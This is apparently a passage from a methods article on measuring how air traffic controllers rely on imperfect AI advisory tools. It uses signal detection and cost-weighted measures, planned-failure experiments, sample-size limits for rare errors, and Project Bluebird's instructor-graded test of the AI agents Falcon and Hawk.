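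A scores 21/30 = 70% for relative AI reliance and 8/14 = 57% for relative self-reliance. B scores 33% and 100%. B now looks less like an ideal user, because B rejected two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. The tool added 15 correct decisions for A, who would have made 164 without it, and 10 for B, who would have made 168. But few safety managers would accept A's gain, which consists of 21 climbs that A would otherwise have delayed, minus six conflicts that A would have avoided without the tool.

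These definitions also make published figures hard to compare unless the reader knows both what each study counted and what it divided by. Under the traditional view, A's over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that counts only the correct first decisions that people changed to wrong ones, and divides that number by all cases of initial disagreement. By that formula, A's over-reliance is 6 out of 44, or 14%.

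In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, people decided before they saw the advice, in at least some of the experiments. This is easy to arrange when people answer one question at a time on a web page, and most of the participants were crowd workers. It is harder with live radar traffic, where a controller forms and revises judgements continuously. Asking for a first judgement may also change the result. The review lists "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer, among the methods that improved reliance. Controllers who must decide first might therefore catch more errors in the trial than they would at work.

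Researchers could avoid interrupting controllers by using solutions the controllers had worked out by hand weeks earlier, as MAHALO did to build its personal models. But MAHALO's controllers were often inconsistent, so an earlier solution is only a rough guide to what a controller would have done on the day.

### Telling good advice from bad

A may accept more errors than B because A is worse at seeing which climbs are unsafe or because A is more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It converts each percentage into a z-score, which is its position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, 50% has a z-score of 0, and 84% has a z-score of about 1.

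discrimination = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

readiness to accept = ½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z for right advice followed | 1.64 | 1.22 |
| z for wrong advice followed | 0.25 | −1.28 |
| Discrimination | 1.39 | 2.50 |
| Readiness to accept | 0.95 | −0.03 |

A is worse at telling safe climbs from unsafe ones and much more willing to accept advisories. If a manager told A to be more careful, and A cut the misuse rate to B's 10% without getting better at telling safe climbs from unsafe ones, A would follow only 98 of the 180 correct advisories. A therefore needs better information about each climb, or more training in judging climbs, as well as a warning.

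A warning on its own may make controllers more willing to report conflicts without making them better at telling real conflicts from false ones. After Masalonis warned controllers about a tool's weakness, they reported more conflicts, whether or not the conflicts were real.

The formulas assume that the evidence for and against a climb varies in the same bell-shaped way, which may not be true. They also fail when someone follows all or none of one kind of advice, because the z-score is then infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a case to each cell of the table, but with only three wrong advisories the result depends heavily on that correction.

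Response times can also help show how people use an aid's advice. Strickland and colleagues asked participants to look for conflicts in simulated traffic, and used a model in which a person gathers evidence for each answer until one has enough. A person can treat the advice as an opinion and still decide from the traffic, or can count the advice itself as evidence. Participants mostly decided from the traffic when the aid had low reliability, and mostly counted the advice as evidence when it had high reliability. People who counted the advice more directly also tended to trust the aid more. This suggests one way trust might affect decisions, though the correlation doesn't establish that it does.

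### What each mistake costs

A delayed climb wastes fuel, and an unsafe one could kill people. Decision-theoretic measures take this into account by giving each mistake a cost. If an overruled safe climb costs 1 unit and an accepted unsafe climb costs k units, then

total cost = right advice overruled + k × wrong advice followed

| Cost of an unsafe climb (k) | A | B | Follow everything | Overrule everything |
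| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 20 | 180 |
| 10 | 129 | 40 | 200 | 180 |
| 100 | 1,209 | 220 | 2,000 | 180 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to follow every advisory. If an unsafe climb is ten times as bad as a delay, B does far better than A or either of the fixed policies. If it is a hundred times as bad, even B would do better to ignore the tool. B's reliance is the same in each case, but a tool that is wrong one time in ten is not accurate enough when an unsafe climb is that much worse than a delay.

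Under the same weighting of errors, following a particular advisory is worthwhile if the probability that it is right is greater than k / (k + 1), which is 91% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 100. Two controllers who agree about a tool's accuracy can therefore reasonably make different decisions if one of them takes the consequences of a conflict more seriously.

Raees and Papangelis cite a decision-theoretic framework by Guo and co-workers, which separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from being unable to tell the cases apart. The signal detection figures allow a rough version of this separation. When k is 10, A's loss totals 129. With the same discrimination and the best possible level of readiness, it would be about 92. A could therefore avoid about 37 units of loss by being more cautious, but the other 92 or so come from not recognising which climbs are unsafe.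 B's loss of 40 is already about as low as B's discrimination allows.

No experiment can determine k, so someone has to choose it, but a project can calculate the result for several values. B has the better result whenever an unsafe climb is more than 1.1 times as bad as a delay, so in this case nobody needs to agree on an exact figure. The calculation assumes that a controller who overrules a bad advisory does something safe instead, which a project would also have to check.

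### Experiments with planned failures

Researchers fill in the right-hand column of the table by making the tool fail on purpose. It is equally important to compare the results with how controllers perform without the tool, because they might have missed a difficult conflict anyway.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, made this comparison with experienced controllers in a simulated Free Flight environment, where pilots share some of the responsibility for decisions. In the first experiment, a reliable conflict aid improved performance and lowered mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one conflict when they worked without it. They could evidently find that conflict, so the aid's failure seems to have made them less likely to look for it. However, the result may depend on the geometry or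 timing of that one conflict, so it is limited support for a general conclusion.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared different kinds of automation failure. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but imperfect automation made their performance significantly worse. Automation prone to missing conflicts seemed to do more harm than automation prone to false alarms, though the difference was only marginal. Controllers felt more confident about working without the automation when it was imperfect, but their trust ratings did not differ. A study that measured only trust could have missed how controllers reacted to the failures.

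Strickland and colleagues also included a condition without an aid. Compared with that condition, people with an aid were more accurate when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong. This is what one would expect if people follow advice partly because it is advice. Average accuracy therefore depends on how often the researchers make the aid fail.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people catch failures better when automation does less for them. Each of 204 students used one of two kinds of automation. The simpler kind highlighted all pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student had to decide which would conflict. The other kind resolved conflicts by itself. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total. The automation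 handled 24 correctly and failed on six, two in each scenario.

Students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students with simpler automation. In that time, an airliner at 480 knots flies about 1.6 nautical miles, nearly a third of the usual five-mile minimum separation. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught. A table of advice followed and overruled would have shown no clear effect, so a project should also record response times. The students with the simpler automation also intervened more often between pairs of aircraft that were not going to conflict, which a count of failures caught would not show.

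The same experiment shows the risk of relying on a single study, because it did not repeat an earlier result from the same group. In the earlier work, people were slower to deal with the automation's failures when they trusted it more than they usually did. In the new experiment, students' odds of catching a failure rose by a factor of 1.36 for each point that their trust was above their own average on a ten-point scale. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as people learned to predict what the automation would do.

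*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter definition of good reliance. Its 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice that was reliable 65% or 90% of the time. To score a "hit", a person had to follow the right recommendation and also say correctly whether the information behind it was accurate, which excludes people who follow good advice without checking it. Showing more of how the tool reached its recommendation removed the extra disuse that came with low reliability, but did not reduce the misuse that came with high reliability. This may be because people who expect a tool to be right have little reason to study its reasoning.

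Most of these participants were students, who lack controllers' skill and their habit of cross-checking. The two experiments with controllers show that professionals are affected too, but student results do not reliably predict how often controllers would miss a failure.

### How many failures are enough

If a controller rejects all three of the wrong advisories in a trial, the record looks perfect. But someone who accepts 63% of wrong advice still has a 5% chance of rejecting three in a row. The true misuse rate could therefore be as high as 63%, using a one-sided 95% limit. When a controller accepts none of n wrong advisories, the limit is

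upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Wrong advisories, none accepted | Misuse rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twenty wrong advisories are enough to tell A from B, because the 95% intervals for their misuse rates (36% to 81% for A, 1% to 32% for B) do not overlap. But twenty are too few to show that B is safe, because even the lower half of B's interval includes rates that nobody would accept for serious conflicts.

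A tool that is wrong once in 1,000 times would have to give 20,000 advisories to produce 20 errors. Researchers can make it fail more often, but then they are testing reliance on a worse tool. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) point out in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* that people are more likely to accept advice they judge to be more reliable. After a few planned failures, controllers will probably start checking more carefully than they would at work, which would make the measured misuse rate too low.

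One solution is to have the tool fail only once for each person. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, used this design in simulated air traffic control to study how people's expectations of reliability affect them. The failure comes as a surprise, much as it would in a control room. But each person either catches or misses the failure only once, so 59 controllers would all have to catch it to bring the upper limit on the miss rate below 5%. If the controllers come from one centre, the first to take part may also tell the others about the failure.

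Testing each controller on several failures requires fewer controllers, but it provides less information than testing a different controller on each failure. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, about 37% of the variation in catching failures was between people, so some people were consistently better at it than others. If four controllers each face five failures, the 20 results are equivalent to roughly 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.37), or about eight, independent results. If the controllers catch every failure, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is therefore about 31%, rather than the 14% that 20 independent results would give.

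A trial could combine the two designs. It could end an otherwise normal run with one unexpected failure, to see whether controllers are still checking the automation. In a separate session afterwards, it could show them many advisories, a good share of them wrong, to measure how well they can tell good advice from bad when they know some of it is bad. A controller who does well in the second session but misses the single failure has the necessary skill but isn't using it.

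### Who decides whether the tool was right

All these measures, and any measure of calibration, need a standard for what counts as a correct answer. Project Bluebird's test of two AI agents shows why checking whether the aircraft stayed far enough apart isn't sufficient.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes how the Bluebird researchers adapted the first course that NATS gives to trainee controllers. The course lasts five months and uses a fictional sector called Medway. Trainees must perform satisfactorily in six areas. The researchers tested the agents on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but left out radio communication and human factors. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises, but the final test used three half-hour exercises that they had not seen, as it does for trainees. Instructors watched and wrote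 a report on each run, and a certified assessor used the reports to pass or fail each agent in each of the four areas.

| Agent | Date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon | January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk | January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk | August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed on safety, although neither let aircraft get too close together. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart without further action from the controller, whatever the wind does and however slowly a pilot responds. The assessor's comments on Hawk, the rule-based agent, list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in this way, which could have let aircraft get too close.

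Suppose a controller supervising Hawk had stepped in on all seven occasions. If the answer key counts only losses of separation, Hawk was right every time and all seven interventions count as disuse. By the instructors' standard, all seven were appropriate. The instructors' standard is better for safety, because a risky instruction is still bad advice even if it happens to turn out well.

However, expert judgement is less consistent than a distance in nautical miles. The researchers had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between instructors was 0.59. They agreed far more than by chance, and were as consistent about agents as about trainees, but a correlation of that size still allows disagreement about individual runs. A project that uses experts to decide whether advice was right should ask several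 who do not know whether the controller followed it.

Bluebird's grades are also more useful than a single measure of competence would be. A controller who knew Hawk's August results would have reason to rely on it to get aircraft to their agreed exit levels, but to watch the separation between aircraft. A controller could estimate an overall figure perfectly and still miss this kind of difference. Suppose the tool that advises on climbs gives 200 advisories, 150 with only level traffic nearby and 50 with nearby traffic that is also climbing or descending.

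| Nearby traffic | Advice right | Tool's accuracy | Controller's estimate | Error in estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 147 of 150 | 98% | 90% | 8 points too low |
| Climbing or descending | 33 of 50 | 66% | 90% | 24 points too high |
| All | 180 of 200 | 90% | 90% | None |

A project could measure calibration by asking controllers how many of the next 20 advisories of each type they expect to be wrong, then comparing their answers with the tool's record. Bluebird's test can't provide that record yet, because a pass doesn't give an error rate, and three half-hour exercises in a training sector contain too few rare situations to estimate how often an agent would fail in them. The test also assessed the agents working alone, so it did not measure whether a controller would notice the instructions that the assessor marked as unsafe.
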